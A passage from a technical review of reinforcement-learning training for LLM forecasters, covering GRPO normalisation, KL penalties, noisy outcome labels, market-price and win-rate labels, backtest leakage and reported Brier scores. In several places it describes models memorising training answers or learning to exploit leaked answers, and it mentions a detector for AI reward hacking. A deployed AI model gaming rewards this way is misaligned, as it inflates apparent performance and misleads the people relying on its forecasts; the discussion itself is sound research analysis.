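| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Both runs with the division ended with a worse Brier loss than the untrained model, whose loss was 0.731. The run with the log reward also did slightly worse than giving every outcome the same probability, which has a loss of 0.771.

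Invalid answers explain part of the gap under the Brier reward. Valid forecasts alone averaged about 0.714 with the division and 0.672 without it, a little less than half the original gap. Under the log reward, invalid answers were rare in both runs, and excluding them hardly changes the gap.

On the forecasts where both models of a pair gave valid answers, the models trained without the division scored significantly better under both rewards, while accuracy didn't differ significantly. The division mostly worsened reliability rather than resolution, and the models trained with it reported more extreme probabilities. This fits the theory, although the theory isn't exact here because each rollout does its own search and may find different evidence. Each condition had only one training run, and the significance tests don't cover variation between runs.

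Turtel, Franklin and colleagues found the same pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model trained on Polymarket questions with four rollouts each. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. When the question was whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press appearance with Macron, the model's reasoning put the probability at "almost zero" and its forecast was 0.000. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were this extreme. Some extreme forecasts are justified, so these shares alone don't measure calibration, but a forecast of 0 is an error when the model's own reasoning treats the event as possible.

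The paper's comparison is weaker evidence about which of the remaining algorithms is best. Of the models trained on 10,000 questions, the one trained with the paper's version of ReMax did best, with a Brier score of 0.199 and an ECE of 0.067, against 0.215 and 0.089 before training. But its learning rate was twice that of the GRPO runs. With 100,000 generated questions added to the training set, ReMax reached a Brier score of 0.190 and GRPO without the division reached 0.192, but the ReMax figure combines seven forecasts per question, which by itself lowers the Brier score.

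The division keeps updates at a similar size when rewards differ in scale, and removing it can cause other problems. *GDPO* (2026) trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time with the division and never without it, at about the same accuracy. The paper's method, which normalises each reward separately before adding them, produced the correct format 81% of the time. A forecasting trainer could normalise the format reward this way because it doesn't depend on the outcome, but normalising the forecasting score would bring back the distortion.

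A safer way to control the step size is to divide by a number that is nearly the same for both outcomes. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, divides by a running average of the standard deviations over all questions. A single question changes this average by at most about 1% of that question's standard deviation, so a yes and a no receive almost the same weight. The change made no clear difference to the results, but that method trains each question towards a known target rather than on a single random outcome.

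### A penalty for leaving the reference model

Many trainers subtract a penalty from the expected reward, equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a reference model. This divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over texts the policy generates, so it grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. The penalty changes which policy is optimal, even if every update is unbiased.

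Let S̄(p) be the expected score of report p. The policy should maximise

Σ π(p) S̄(p) − β Σ π(p) log(π(p)/π_ref(p)),

with probabilities that add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(p) equal to the same constant gives

π(p) ∝ π_ref(p) · exp(S̄(p)/β).

For the Brier score the second factor is proportional to exp(−(p − q)²/β), a bell curve around q with a variance of β/2. If the reference model's reports also follow a bell curve, with mean μ and variance s², the product is another bell curve, with mean

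(2s²q + βμ) / (2s² + β).

The best policy's reports therefore still vary, and their average lies between the target and the reference model's average report. The table uses a target of 0.7 and a reference model whose reports have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

| β | Mean report | Standard deviation of reports | Added Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
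| 0.005 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.0036 |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.015 |

Bereket and Leskovec used a β of 0.001, and Turtel, Franklin and colleagues started from 0.005. A given β distorts the trained model's reports more when the reference model's reports vary less. If the reference model's reports had a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 0.1, a β of 0.005 would hold the trained model's mean report at 0.53.

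The penalty also discourages drift into gibberish. Because the reward depends only on the report, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among all texts that end in the same report. *AlphaBet* nevertheless sets β to zero, as do Turtel and colleagues in their comparison of scoring rules, because the penalty trades forecast quality against closeness to the reference model.

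Regularly replacing the reference model removes most of the penalty's drawback. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues reset it to the current policy at the start of each outer iteration of training. If each iteration reached its optimum, n iterations would multiply the original distribution by exp(n·S̄(p)/β), the same as dividing β by n. The penalty then slows the model's movement away from the original distribution without limiting how far it can eventually move.

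In practice the software may not follow even the penalised objective exactly. GRPO uses sampled tokens to estimate the divergence, commonly with a formula called K3, and differentiates the estimate. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the K3 gradient is biased although the estimate itself is correct on average. The bias arises because differentiating the formula alone ignores how the policy's parameters affect which tokens are sampled. For a single-token report, this gives the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy. Under the Brier score, the optimal policy's probability of reporting p is then proportional to π_ref(p)/(c + (p − q)²), where c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This falls off more slowly than a bell curve, so the model still occasionally reports values far from q. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*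 (2026) describes an alternative estimator whose gradient is unbiased as long as the rollouts come from the current policy.

### Old rollouts and mismatched software

The rollouts used in an update often don't come from the exact policy being updated. *AlphaBet*'s version without a notebook collects 2,048 rollouts at a time and makes two updates on 1,024 each, so the second update uses rollouts from a slightly older policy. Differences between the sampling and training programs have a similar effect, even if both load the same parameters.

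These errors are less dangerous for the reported probability than the division is, because they depend on the text and not on the outcome. Suppose the sampler writes a report 10% more often than the policy in training would. That report's advantage then counts 10% too much whether the outcome is yes or no, so a positive expected advantage stays positive. If the model could adjust the probability of each report separately, q would remain the optimum.

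Clipping could in principle break this symmetry, because it acts differently on positive and negative advantages, and the sign of a report's advantage depends on the outcome. *AlphaBet* lets a token's probability rise by 28% but fall by only 20% before clipping takes effect. Bereket and Leskovec tested the more common symmetric version on their artificial questions, with ten updates per batch instead of one. Without the division, the ECE rose only from 0.002 to 0.005, even at a threshold of 0.1%, which clipped almost every change. With the division, it was 0.239 in every case. Gao and colleagues' explanation is that a policy stops changing once it reaches a resting point, so the probability ratio stays at 1 and clipping has no effect.

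Clipping can't repair a disagreement between the two programs, as *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) points out. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two sources of error by splitting the correction for each token into two ratios:

- The update ratio is the token's current probability in the training program divided by its probability there at the time of sampling.
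- The mismatch ratio is the token's probability in the training program at the time of sampling divided by its probability in the sampling program.

PPO and GRPO normally clip only the update ratio. According to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the numerical disagreement between the training and inference programs stays roughly constant during training, while the lag between policies grows with the size of the updates. Making the two programs compute identical probabilities therefore removes the disagreement but not the lag, as *Router Drift Control* (2026) notes.

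Small errors add up in long texts. If the two programs' log probabilities differ by independent random errors of 0.01 per token, the total error after 1,000 tokens is typically about 0.3, which changes the probability of the text by a factor of 1.4. After 10,000 tokens it is about 1, a factor of 2.7. Correcting for the probability of the whole text would give a few rollouts very large weights. Correcting each token's probability separately, given the text before it, is steadier but doesn't correct for how often the sampler reaches that text.

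The main danger of disagreement between sampling and training is instability. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) cites evidence that sudden increases in this disagreement contributed to the collapse of GRPO training. Models such as GLM-4.5-Air are especially vulnerable to this because they send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, and a tiny numerical difference can change which ones. *AlphaBet* therefore records which subnetworks each token goes through during sampling and uses the same ones in training.

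When a forecasting model is trained live, its rollouts become outdated while questions wait to resolve. If a question takes 90 days to resolve, the reward is for forecasts made by a 90-day-old version of the model. A trainer who has kept the original evidence can avoid this by having the current model forecast the question again once the outcome is known, provided the model hasn't learned the outcome in the meantime.

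### Notes that earn no credit

The version of *AlphaBet* with a notebook departs from its objective in a different way, because the agent isn't rewarded for notes that improve later forecasts. Notes written after the agent has settled on its forecast can't affect that forecast's score either, so apart from the format penalties, the reward doesn't systematically encourage the agent to make them useful.

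This doesn't change the best report on any date, which is still the probability given the evidence and notes at hand. It can only leave the agent with worse notes. The results are consistent with this. On the main test set, the version with a notebook had a Brier loss of 0.630, compared with 0.626 without one, even though each training step took about 2.3 times as long. The difference is far too small to show that the notebook did harm, but there was no visible benefit. *AlphaBet* suggests the missing credit as a plausible reason and leaves the remedy to future work. One option is to weight each date's text by the sum of that date's score and all later ones. The notes would then get credit for the later scores they help improve, but the updates would be noisier, because all the scores for an event depend on the same outcome.

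## What can a model learn from one outcome per question?

Even an unbiased update points towards the target probability q only on average, and a real question contributes just one outcome to that average. Suppose q is 0.7 for the tariff announcement, and compare reports of 0.7 and 0.6. If the announcement comes, 0.7 has the lower Brier loss, by 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. If it doesn't, 0.7 has the higher loss, by 0.49 − 0.36 = 0.13. The expected gain from the right report is therefore

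0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01,

while the gain on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. Averaging over n independent questions divides that standard deviation by √n, so it takes about 84 questions for the expected gain to equal one standard error, and 336 for it to equal two.

### How many questions it takes to correct an error

If a report is off by d, correcting it lowers the expected Brier loss by d², and the standard deviation per question is 2d√(q(1 − q)). The gain equals one standard error after

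n = 4q(1 − q)/d²

questions. The table gives this number for several errors and targets.

| Error d | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 21 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 84 | 19 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 336 | 76 |
| 0.02 | 2,500 | 2,100 | 475 |

Training can correct gross errors quickly, but each halving of the error multiplies the required number of questions by four.

The number of questions that share an error also matters. If a model's forecasts are all 0.1 too low, all 10,000 of Mantic's training questions provide evidence of the error. If the model underestimates only the chance of trade announcements by one administration, perhaps a few dozen do. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the noisiness-sparsity problem, because outcomes are uncertain and similar events are rare. It proposes collecting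 far more questions from markets, public databases and news, and using older events that the model recalls poorly.

Bereket and Leskovec's simulation avoided the problem because its 10,000 questions fell into 20 categories, which gave about 500 outcomes for each hidden probability. News questions don't come in such categories, so what a model learns from one depends on which others it treats as similar. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proves that if inputs never repeat, no finite set of outcomes can establish that a deterministic forecaster is right about individual cases, and no learning algorithm is guaranteed to produce one that is.

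The size of the updates matters too. As a simplified model of training, suppose that each comparable question moves the report a fraction α of the way towards its outcome:

p ← p + α(y − p).

With α = 0.1 and a target of 0.7, the reported probability moves halfway to the target in about 7 questions, but afterwards it keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of 0.11. With α = 0.01, moving halfway takes about 69 questions, and the standard deviation falls to 0.03. A trainer can get both fast early progress and small later fluctuations by starting with large updates and gradually shrinking them.

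### More rollouts and more passes

As the three-report example showed, extra rollouts can't replace extra questions. For K comparable questions with G rollouts each, the variance of the average update has the form

(V_outcome + V_sampling/G)/K.

Raising G shrinks only the part that comes from sampling texts, not the part that comes from the outcomes.

In forecasting, all the rollouts for a question share one outcome, so sampling more of them does not cancel the noise in that outcome. More sampling does help with some other noisy rewards. In an experiment on mathematics problems, *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) simulates an unreliable grader by deciding separately for each response whether to flip its right-or-wrong label. The flips partly cancel within a group, and they cancel more fully as the group grows.

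Repeated passes over the same questions don't average out the noise either, because each question always has the same outcome. They also give the model time to memorise the answers, and memorising them earns the best possible score on the training questions. Names and dates make nearly every prompt unique, so the model can tell the questions apart. There is also little to memorise. In the dataset that Turtel and colleagues used to compare scoring rules, 27% of the 7,076 training questions resolved yes, so an efficient code could store all the answers in about 750 bytes.

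Suppose the tariff announcement came, and the model applies the simplified update to this question alone, with α = 0.1. The first pass moves its report from the correct value of 0.7 to 0.73, which does little harm. After ten passes the report is 0.90, and after thirty it is 0.99. If the model reaches certainty on all such training questions, its training loss falls from 0.21 to 0. If it then answers new questions of this kind as the earlier model did, writing "100" 70% of the time and "0" otherwise, its loss on them is 0.42.

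Going through the questions only once avoids most of this. During the first pass, the model forecasts each question before training on its outcome, so the training reward also measures performance on unseen questions. It no longer does so if several questions depend on the same event, because training on one then reveals the answer to another.

Evidence from training with a single pass over the data is mildly reassuring. *RH-Detect* (2026) trains a model for one epoch, or 588 updates, to state the probability that another AI system has exploited a flaw in its reward. With GRPO and the reward 1 − (p − y)², training stayed stable and the reported probabilities didn't drift steadily towards an extreme. But the average reward was only about 0.7 to 0.8, close to the 0.75 that always reporting 0.5 would have earned. The task also had less irreducible uncertainty than forecasting, because the labels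 recorded something that had already happened.

If a trainer does make several passes, the usual protection is to stop when performance on held-out questions gets worse. Large networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual labels, and *Learning with Noisy Ground Truth* (2024) cites a 2020 proof by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak that early stopping makes gradient descent robust to label noise. But each held-out question also has only one outcome. On 207 questions, the size of Chandak and colleagues' validation set, changing the forecast from 0.6 to 0.7 for events that have a probability of 0.7 improves the score by only about 1.6 standard errors, so choosing the best of many checkpoints depends partly on luck.

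### Reasoning rewarded by luck

A policy gradient also reinforces bad arguments that reach a good forecast by luck. *OpenForecaster*, a post about training models on open questions, gives this as a reason to avoid yes-or-no questions. A model is unlikely to guess the name of Ukraine's next prime minister by chance, but one that picks yes or no at random is right half the time. Lee and colleagues raise the same concern and suggest additional rewards and subquestions that test parts of the reasoning.

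Over many questions, the noise in the reported probability averages out because a strictly proper scoring rule pulls the report back towards q. The rule doesn't score the argument, so if a few lucky outcomes make a bad argument more common, the rule doesn't reverse the change, although a penalty for moving away from the reference model would.

Repeated passes make this worse. A model that has memorised the tariff announcement can use the January articles to argue persuasively that it will happen, and the reward reinforces the argument as well as the certainty. Xu and colleagues warn that an agent's reasoning may be coherent but not support its conclusion, and that this is especially hard to detect in forecasting because nobody knows the outcome yet.

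### Replacing the outcome with a smoother label

A trainer can reduce the noise by scoring the report against something less variable than the outcome. Let t be any label between 0 and 1, and let the reward be −(p − t)². Among questions that look the same to the model, the expected loss is

(p − average t)² + variance of t.

The best report is therefore the average label. When the label t is the outcome, its average is q and its variance is q(1 − q). If the trainer knew q and used it as the label, the best report would still be q, but the variance would be zero. If q were 0.7, for example, a report of 0.7 would score 0.01 better than a report of 0.6 every time.

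*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) makes a similar substitution in a guessing game, where the trainer can compute the expectation. The model learns to ask questions that identify an animal. One reward measures the information gained from the answer received, and the other averages that gain over all possible animals and answers. The model trained on the average solved 43.3% of games, compared with 34.0% for the model trained on the first reward. It also did better on plants and countries, but worse on celebrities (17.3% against 23.3%). The paper doesn't claim that lower variance is the only cause of the improvement.

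Forecasters don't know q, so they have to use a substitute, whose average may differ from q.

| Label | Best report | Variance at q = 0.7 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | q | 0.21 | Noise, and memorisation over repeated passes |
| Market price | Average price of such questions | Usually much lower | The market's errors |
| Win rate in similar past cases | Average recorded rate | Low if there are many cases | Ignores evidence outside the table |

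How much error in a label is acceptable depends on how many outcomes the trainer has. An estimate of a target probability q from n independent outcomes has an expected squared error of q(1 − q)/n, and a noiseless label that is off by b has a squared error of b². For a target of 0.7 and a label that is off by 0.05, the two errors are equal at 84 outcomes, so the label is more accurate only when there are fewer comparable questions than that. If the label is off by 0.02, the threshold rises to 525.

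### Arithmetic answers turned into coin flips

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, a master's-level Oxford thesis dated October 2025, Levy (2026) compared training on outcomes with training on true probabilities, using a task where both were known. Levy took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in three ways. In the first, the reward was based on the squared distance to the correct answer. In the second, the answer was treated as a percentage chance and used to draw a random label, so a problem with the answer 40 was labelled 100 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. In the third, the reward depended only on using the right format.

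Levy then measured how often the model gave the original answer. Two runs used different seeds for the coin flips. In one, the model trained on coin flips came close to the model trained on correct answers, and in the other it came close to the model trained only on format. Levy therefore repeated the coin-flip training with more seeds. After 512 examples, accuracy averaged about 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.025, compared with 0.75 for correct answers and about 0.675 for format alone.

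The gap of four standard deviations to the correct-answer condition is convincing. Levy also concludes that the coin flips usually did harm, but this rests on a difference of only one standard deviation from the format condition. The measure is also strict, counting a report of 41 as wrong if the answer is 40. By the formula above, it would take the outcomes of about 9,600 comparable questions to distinguish these two reports at one standard error.

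Another explanation for part of the gap is that Levy used GRPO with division by the standard deviation, which distorts the incentive when the label is a random outcome but not when it is fixed. In a note added to the second version, dated 25 October 2026, Levy regrets not removing the division and says that keeping it weakens the thesis's results on training with outcomes.

The same caution applies to an experiment with real events. Levy trained models on resolved questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus, and let them read old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models ended up predicting 50% on every question. Levy attributes this to the noise of single outcomes. But even with noisy outcomes, a model that has learned nothing about individual questions does best by predicting the base rate, which is 50% only if half the questions resolve yes.

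Other groups have trained on outcomes alone with better results. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, improved the Brier score of Qwen3-32B this way. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues used about 100,000 questions, compared with Levy's 512 examples. In *Do Your Own Research*, the agent's calibration error fell by 31% and its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per rollout. Models can therefore learn from single outcomes, but these results don't show how much faster they would have learned from true probabilities.

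### Market prices as labels

Levy's main experiment replaced outcomes with prices from Polymarket. In the best case, a price is an unbiased label for q and is less noisy than the outcome. Suppose several questions look alike to the model and have a target of 0.7, but traders know more and correctly price half of them at 0.9 and half at 0.5. The prices average 0.7, and their variance is 0.04, compared with 0.21 for the outcomes. The model then needs 16 questions, rather than 84, to learn to report 0.7 instead of 0.6.

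Training on market prices works only if the prices are calibrated and traders know everything the model knows. If the model finds evidence that the market has missed, training on the price keeps it from learning to forecast better than the market. For example, if the evidence supports 0.8 but the price is 0.6, training on the price rewards a forecast of 0.6, while training on outcomes would reward 0.8. Prices can also be systematically wrong, as Moshrefi (2026) argues for sports markets in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*.

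Levy used the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume, and trained on each once. Another language model summarised the relevant news. For a price m, the reward was

m log p + (1 − m) log(1 − p),

which is the expected log score if the event has probability m. Levy capped the loss at 5. The table gives the average reward on the last 128 questions, with two training runs per model size.

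| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | not trained |

Always forecasting 0.5 would score −0.69 whatever the prices were. The untrained Qwen models did worse than this, and Claude did only slightly better. The trained models' forecasts were much closer to the market prices, but this makes them better forecasters only to the extent that the market is right. Claude also had no training in matching prices.

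Models of all three sizes scored about the same, which Levy attributes to the limited information in the summaries. One summary wrongly implied that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had broken down by a deadline, and the model reported 100% when the market price was 0.6%. But the models could also have scored alike because they all learned to report a simple average. If prices in this set averaged 0.1, always reporting 0.1 would score −0.33. Longer summaries improved the small models' scores somewhat, which couldn't happen if those models always gave the same forecast, and improved Claude's much more.

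In a later note, Levy also checks whether the summaries revealed the label. Of 1,024 summaries, one contained the exact market price and seven contained figures close to it. Four of these eight were from the experiment in the table, and Levy calculates that they could change the gap between two models by at most 5 × 4/512 ≈ 0.04. This limit is an average over all 512 questions. If all four were among the 128 evaluation questions, the limit would be about 0.16, still less than the gap of 0.2 to 0.3 between Claude and the trained models.

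Levy has since returned to using real outcomes as labels, training the much larger DeepSeek V3.1 to gather its own evidence with date-restricted tools. Training on prices from busy markets had quickly improved forecasts on similar questions, but the improvement carried over poorly to others. Levy suspects that these markets attract so much commentary that the model learns to look for a good forecast online instead of working one out. The newer system improved when trained on outcomes, but Levy also changed the model, the tools and the training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

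### Win rates from past games

Sport offers a different substitute, because similar situations recur. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) train a seven-billion-parameter model to estimate the probability that the team with the ball will win an American football game. Training failed when they scored each forecast against the result of the game. They attribute the failure to the high variance of the reward, which pulls the model towards whichever result occurred. All the plays in a game also share one result, so many plays can contain few independent outcomes.

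Their alternative reward compares the reported probability with how often teams in similar situations won in the past. Suppose teams in a comparable position won 300 of 1,000 earlier games. The label is then 0.3, even if the team in question goes on to win. They call the reward "label-free", though it still depends on recorded outcomes, averaged before training rather than during it. Analysts already use such averages to check forecasts. *iWinRNFL* (2017), a win-probability model for the same league, notes that each game can be played only once, so it compares its probabilities with the share of wins over many instances.

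With the new reward and no written reasoning, the model became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than an untrained frontier model. However, the trained model, the frontier model and a plain table of win rates all had the same Brier score. The formula for labels predicts this, because the best report under this reward is the table's entry. Training can therefore teach the model to reproduce the table but not to improve on it.

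The betting market was slightly more accurate, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information that the other forecasters lacked. Adding that information to the prompt wouldn't help under their reward, because a table based on score, time and field position gives the same label whether or not the quarterback is injured. Outcomes would show that teams with an injured quarterback win less often, but only after many such injuries.

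Old win rates can also go out of date. *The Calibration-Leverage Tradeoff in Exactly Solvable Win-Probability Models* (2026), which studies run chases in cricket, finds a large shift in scoring between the seasons used to fit its models and the later seasons used to test them. There is a second problem if the trainer calculates the label from a model of the game instead of counting wins. Given the same description of the match, a flexible statistical model had a log loss 0.094 nats lower than a calculation that worked backwards from the end of the game.

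### Keeping the gradient off the reasoning

Singh and colleagues found a second failure when the model reasoned before answering. Optimising the final probability made the reasoning incoherent, which a score for that probability alone can't correct. They tried removing the reasoning, and they also tried masking it, so that the loss skips the reasoning tokens and trains only the forecast that follows. With masking, the model's reasoning still supported its forecast.

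A mask on the model's own reasoning changes the gradient, unlike FutureWorld's mask on search results. Training with this mask, like training with ConfTuner, doesn't make good arguments more common. This may do little harm in football, because the score, the clock and the position of the ball already contain much of the useful information, but it matters more for news questions.

Masking also leaves little to train if the reasoning already determines the answer, as it did in Yaldiz and colleagues' experiments. If the masked reasoning ends with "about 90%", training can lower the forecast to 70% only by teaching the model to write a number that doesn't follow from its reasoning.

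## How well do models trained this way forecast?

Models trained with proper scoring rules have mostly forecast real events better than the models they started from, and some have matched much larger models. Markets and crowds were still more accurate in the two studies that made the comparison. How far to trust these findings depends on how good the test questions are, and good questions are hard to make.

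### Questions about events that are already over

Waiting for events to resolve is slow, so most studies train and test models on past events. A model can't have learned about anything that happens after developers freeze its weights. In a backtest, a researcher therefore picks a date after that point, gives the model only news published by then, and scores its forecast against the recorded outcome.

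Prediction markets are one source of questions. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date between the market's opening and its scheduled close, and gave the model headlines from before that date. The test questions include whether Apple will launch an iPhone SE on 19 February and whether the highest temperature in London on a certain day will be 37 or 38°F.

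Language models can write far more questions from news archives. Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write three questions for each of about 248,000 articles, with a short answer taken from the article. A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, rejected 60% of the candidates, usually because the article didn't settle the answer clearly. It then picked the best question per article and rewrote any that gave the answer away. After further filtering, 52,183 of the roughly 745,000 original questions remained. As a check, Qwen3-32B answered 95% of them correctly when it could read the source article.

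A question written from the article that reports the answer can give away part of that answer. If the question is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July, the model can infer that a confirmation is coming. *Future-as-Label* avoids this by writing each question only from articles published before the forecast date. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then looks up the outcome in later sources. Turtel and colleagues discard questions that this model can't resolve with high confidence, so the remaining events may be more newsworthy than those a user would ask about.

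Most of the studies also test on a later period than they train on, because one event's outcome often reveals another's. In the Polymarket study, every test forecast is dated after the last training question resolved. *AlphaBet* trains on forecasts dated up to February 2026 and tests on events that closed between March and May. *Future-as-Label* trains on forecasts made up to 30 January 2025 and tests on those made from 1 February, although some of the January questions must have resolved in February.

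Mantic's guest post for Thinking Machines is an exception, because its training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025 and its test is a tournament from the second quarter of 2025. The model had not seen the test questions, but rewards on later training questions can teach it a little about events in the test period. For example, the answer to a question from the autumn may depend on how a dispute in the spring ended. The effect is probably small, but a chronological split would have ruled it out.

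### What leaks do to a forecaster

Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.20, and the news it is given reveals the answers to one in ten test questions. If the model uses those answers, its score on those questions drops to about zero and its average drops to 0.18. This 0.02 drop is nearly as large as the 0.025 improvement in the Polymarket study.

Leaks in the training data do more lasting harm, because training with a proper scoring rule rewards the model for exploiting them. In an invented example, when newspapers report that officials have agreed to drop a tariff, an announcement follows 70% of the time. But in half of the training prompts with such a report, the report is misdated and was written after the announcement. The model can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart, so its best forecast for all of them is 0.85, the average of 0.7 and 1. On live questions, where nothing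 leaks, 0.85 is too high and adds 0.0225 to the expected Brier loss. A test set with the same fault would also reward 0.85, so the evaluator wouldn't notice the problem.

Chandak and colleagues found that over 40% of the questions their pipeline had selected contained the answer word for word, despite instructions to avoid this. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 30,000 unfiltered questions, its forecasts got worse, possibly because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 30,000 questions with the leaked answers removed improved its forecasts. Training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved them more.

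Search engines can also leak later information, even with a date filter. A newspaper may update an article long after its publication date, and the ranking of search results can reflect what happened later. Chandak and colleagues and *AlphaBet* therefore search a fixed archive, CommonCrawl News, which stores articles as they were when it collected them. Chandak and colleagues also use only articles from at least a month before the question resolves. This further reduces the risk of leaks, but it withholds news that a live forecaster would have.

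The Polymarket study used a search service, Exa.ai. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 read the news for each test question, and dropped the question if o3 found information that should not have been available. They don't describe a similar check for the training questions, so their model may have learned from leaked information. Mantic doesn't explain how it kept later articles out of the research it compiled for past events.

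The choice of questions can also leak answers. Suppose a researcher collects resolved questions in March, including one about whether an event will happen before December. That question can only have resolved by March if the event has already happened, so the answer is yes. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues guard against this by testing only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed when they built the dataset.

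The remaining source of possible leakage is the model's own memory, which Xu and colleagues call parametric leakage. *AlphaBet* handles this well, since its base model, GLM-4.5-Air, came out on 28 July 2025 and the first training forecast is dated 1 August. *Future-as-Label* is less clear. It states that its training events all resolved after Qwen3's knowledge cutoff, but Chandak and colleagues point out that Qwen3 has no official cutoff. Its weights were released in April 2025, and many of the events predate that release. Still, untrained Qwen3-32B scored 0.247 and 0.243 on the two test sets, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5, so it can't have remembered many outcomes.

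FutureWorld, the environment with daily questions, avoids these problems because it asks about the next day's outcomes, which nobody can look up yet.

### The scores

The table shows the systems for which exact scores are available. "Multi-outcome Brier" is the version summed over all possible answers.

| System and base model | Test | Measure | Before training | After training | For comparison |
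|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1,265 Polymarket questions | Brier | 0.215 | 0.190 | Market price: 0.151 |
| *Future-as-Label*, Qwen3-32B | 293 Metaculus questions | Brier | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B: 0.211 |
| *Future-as-Label*, Qwen3-32B | 500 generated questions | Brier | 0.243 | 0.198 | Qwen3-235B: 0.226 |
| Mantic, GPT-OSS-120B | Metaculus AI tournament, second quarter of 2025 | Baseline score (higher is better) | 38.6 | 45.8 | Always 18.8%: 22.3 |
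| *AlphaBet*, GLM-4.5-Air | Forecast-Dojo: 797 forecasts on 230 events | Multi-outcome Brier | 0.731 | 0.626 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.624 |
| *AlphaBet*, GLM-4.5-Air | FutureX: 343 questions | Multi-outcome Brier | 0.612 | 0.528 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.497 |

Scores from different rows can't be compared. *AlphaBet*'s 0.626 looks much worse than the 0.190 in the first row partly because its scale runs to 2 instead of 1 and its Forecast-Dojo events have almost eight possible outcomes on average. Giving every outcome the same probability scores 0.771 on those events and 0.25 on yes-or-no questions. Even two sets of yes-or-no questions can differ greatly in difficulty. Xu and colleagues decline to build a leaderboard across papers, partly because an audit of 12 benchmark papers found that the papers often left out important details of how the agents worked.

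In the final version of the Polymarket study, the seven-forecast ReMax ensemble had a Brier score of 0.190 (95% confidence interval 0.178 to 0.203) and an ECE of 0.062. OpenAI's o1, a leading reasoning model at the time and probably 10 to 100 times larger, had a Brier score of 0.202 and an ECE of 0.093. The ensemble's lead over o1 in Brier score was significant at the 5% level. The model trained with GRPO without the division had a slightly smaller lead, which was not significant.

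Mantic's baseline score is a rescaled log score, 100 · (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome. It is 0 when p is 0.5 and 100 when p is 1. Converting the average scores back into probabilities gives a geometric mean p of about 65% for the untrained model and about 69% for the trained one. Always forecasting 18.8%, the share of similar questions that resolved yes in the previous tournament, would give 58%. The trained model scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model in the comparison, but the post gives no margin of error.

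On Forecast-Dojo, *AlphaBet*'s intervals are 0.685 to 0.777 before training and 0.574 to 0.677 after, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. The tie with Claude Sonnet 4.6 is much less certain, since either model could be ahead by several hundredths.

OpenForecaster-8B, the model that Chandak and colleagues trained on open questions, scored better than GPT-OSS-120B on 302 questions from May to August 2025. They took these questions from different news outlets than the training questions, so that the model couldn't benefit from having learned the habits of particular newspapers. Its accuracy was higher than Qwen3-235B's but a little below that of some other large models. On FutureX it had the highest accuracy by a wide margin, but only 86 questions were suitable, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of more than five percentage points.

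In FutureWorld, Han and colleagues trained three small agents of three to eight billion parameters for eight days, each on roughly 2,600 questions that resolved in time for training. They then had all nine versions of each agent, from day 0 to day 8, forecast the same 500 new questions on one day. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved from version to version, and the last version beat the first in most subject areas. But part of the improvement may come from looking up market prices. A single test day is also a narrow sample, because one heatwave or one fall in share prices can decide many questions.

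### Better judgement or better calibration?

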